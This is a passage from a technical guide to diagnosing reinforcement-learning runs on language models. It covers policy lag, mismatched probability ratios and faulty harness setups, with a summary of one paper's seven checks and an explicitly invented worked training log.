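| The model recites tool output | Tool output in the loss | Print the loss mask for one trajectory |
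| Gap between engines at identical weights | Number format, kernels or sampling settings | Short run with better-matched engines |
| Gap grows until the sampler gets new weights, then shrinks | Policy lag | Restart without lag |
| Clipped share is exactly zero while the gap grows | The ratio uses recomputed probabilities | Check the denominator in the code |
| Equal rewards within most groups | Problems too easy or too hard, or answers nearly identical | Read several groups and check their success rates |
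| Entropy and mismatch rise together | Old samples, mismatched engines or both | Restart without lag, then match the engines |
| Answers grow longer, accuracy stays flat | Cut-off answers, or a loss that favours length | Count cut-off answers, then change how the loss averages tokens |
| Huge gradient norm on the first step | Wrong clipping range or another setting | Compare the settings with the method's original paper |

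### Setup faults that changed a comparison

Measurements can be accurate and still come from a different experiment than the one the researcher intended. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) reports four such faults in its own comparison of methods for training on old samples. The method under test, SAN, gives less weight to tokens whose probability under the trainer is below the average for the answer, so it doesn't need the sampler's probabilities. Pan compared it with PPO's clip and truncated importance sampling (TIS). With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, SAN at first performed best in two separate training programs.

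In the PPO runs, the denominator of the ratio was the trainer's own recomputed probability. With one update per batch, the ratio was always 1, so the clip never acted and the logged clipped share was zero on every update. The runs therefore had no off-policy correction, although the sampler received new weights only every 96 updates and the KL divergence between sampler and trainer reached 7 to 9 per token. At a divergence of 8, the trainer gives a typical sampled token about 1/3,000 of the sampler's probability. Accuracy fell from a peak of 73–74% to below 30%. TIS, which used the sampler's recorded probabilities, finished at 76–79%, about level with a variant of SAN.

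The launch script also overwrote the random seed in the TIS runs, so three runs labelled with different seeds used the same data order. With the correct seeds and new weights every 64 updates, SAN led by only 0.9 points on average.

The second program stored batches so that it could train on old data, but its first 33 updates all used the same 48 answers. The log recorded the data's age correctly but not which batch each update used. TIS's reward fell to zero after update 50, and a falling ESS suggested that the importance weights were to blame. With a new batch for every update, TIS reached a reward of 0.70, but SAN still did better on test problems (75% to 77%, against 67% to 68%), so this fault explains only part of SAN's lead. The last fault was that the code for two variants of SAN didn't match the description in the draft, which changed how to interpret the results.

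Pan turns these lessons into seven checks:

1. Log the ratio against the sampler's recorded probabilities.
2. Print the full settings of every run.
3. Count the distinct training batches.
4. Compute each loss on a fixed input and compare it with its equation.
5. Find where each baseline begins to fail.
6. Compare the methods seed by seed.
7. Read the code and logs against every claim.

The evidence comes from one small model on school mathematics, but the first four checks take little time in a run of any size.

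### An invented log, read step by step

The numbers in this example are invented. A team trains a model on mathematics with GRPO, makes one update per batch and gives the sampler new weights every 16 updates. The team measures $k_3$ and the largest log-probability gap just before each refresh, using the sampler's recorded probabilities.

| Update | Reward | Separate score | $k_3$ | Largest gap | Clipped | Entropy | Gradient norm | Length |
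|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0% | 0.35 | 0.2 | 1,900 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.002 | 1.2 | 0% | 0.33 | 0.2 | 2,100 |
| 300 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.006 | 3.7 | 0% | 0.36 | 0.2 | 2,300 |
| 350 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.040 | 5.8 | 0% | 0.62 | 0.4 | 3,400 |
| 400 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.310 | 9.1 | 0% | 1.70 | 3.0 | 5,200 |

1. The reward drops by 64% between updates 350 and 400 and stays low for the next ten, so this is a collapse by YSS and colleagues' rule.
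2. The separate score falls too, which makes exploitation of the reward unlikely. Answers from update 350 begin with sound reasoning and then wander into unrelated words. Only 3% reach the length limit, so cut-off answers don't explain the decline.
3. The largest gap triples between updates 200 and 300, while the reward is still rising and the entropy and gradient norm have hardly moved. The trouble therefore began before update 300.
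4. The clipped share is exactly zero while $k_3$ grows 300-fold. The code confirms that the ratio uses recomputed probabilities, so nothing in the loss corrects for lag.
5. The team loads the weights from update 300 into both engines and scores the same answers. The largest gap is 1.0 and $k_3$ is 0.001, about the same as at update 100. Most of the logged gap must therefore come from lag.
6. The team restarts twice from update 200. With the original schedule, the run fails again near update 350. With new weights for the sampler after every update, it is still improving at update 800.
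7. A third restart goes back to the 16-update schedule and adds TIS with the sampler's recorded probabilities. If it also passes update 800, the team can keep the faster schedule. If it fails, the team has to refresh the sampler more often or lower the learning rate.
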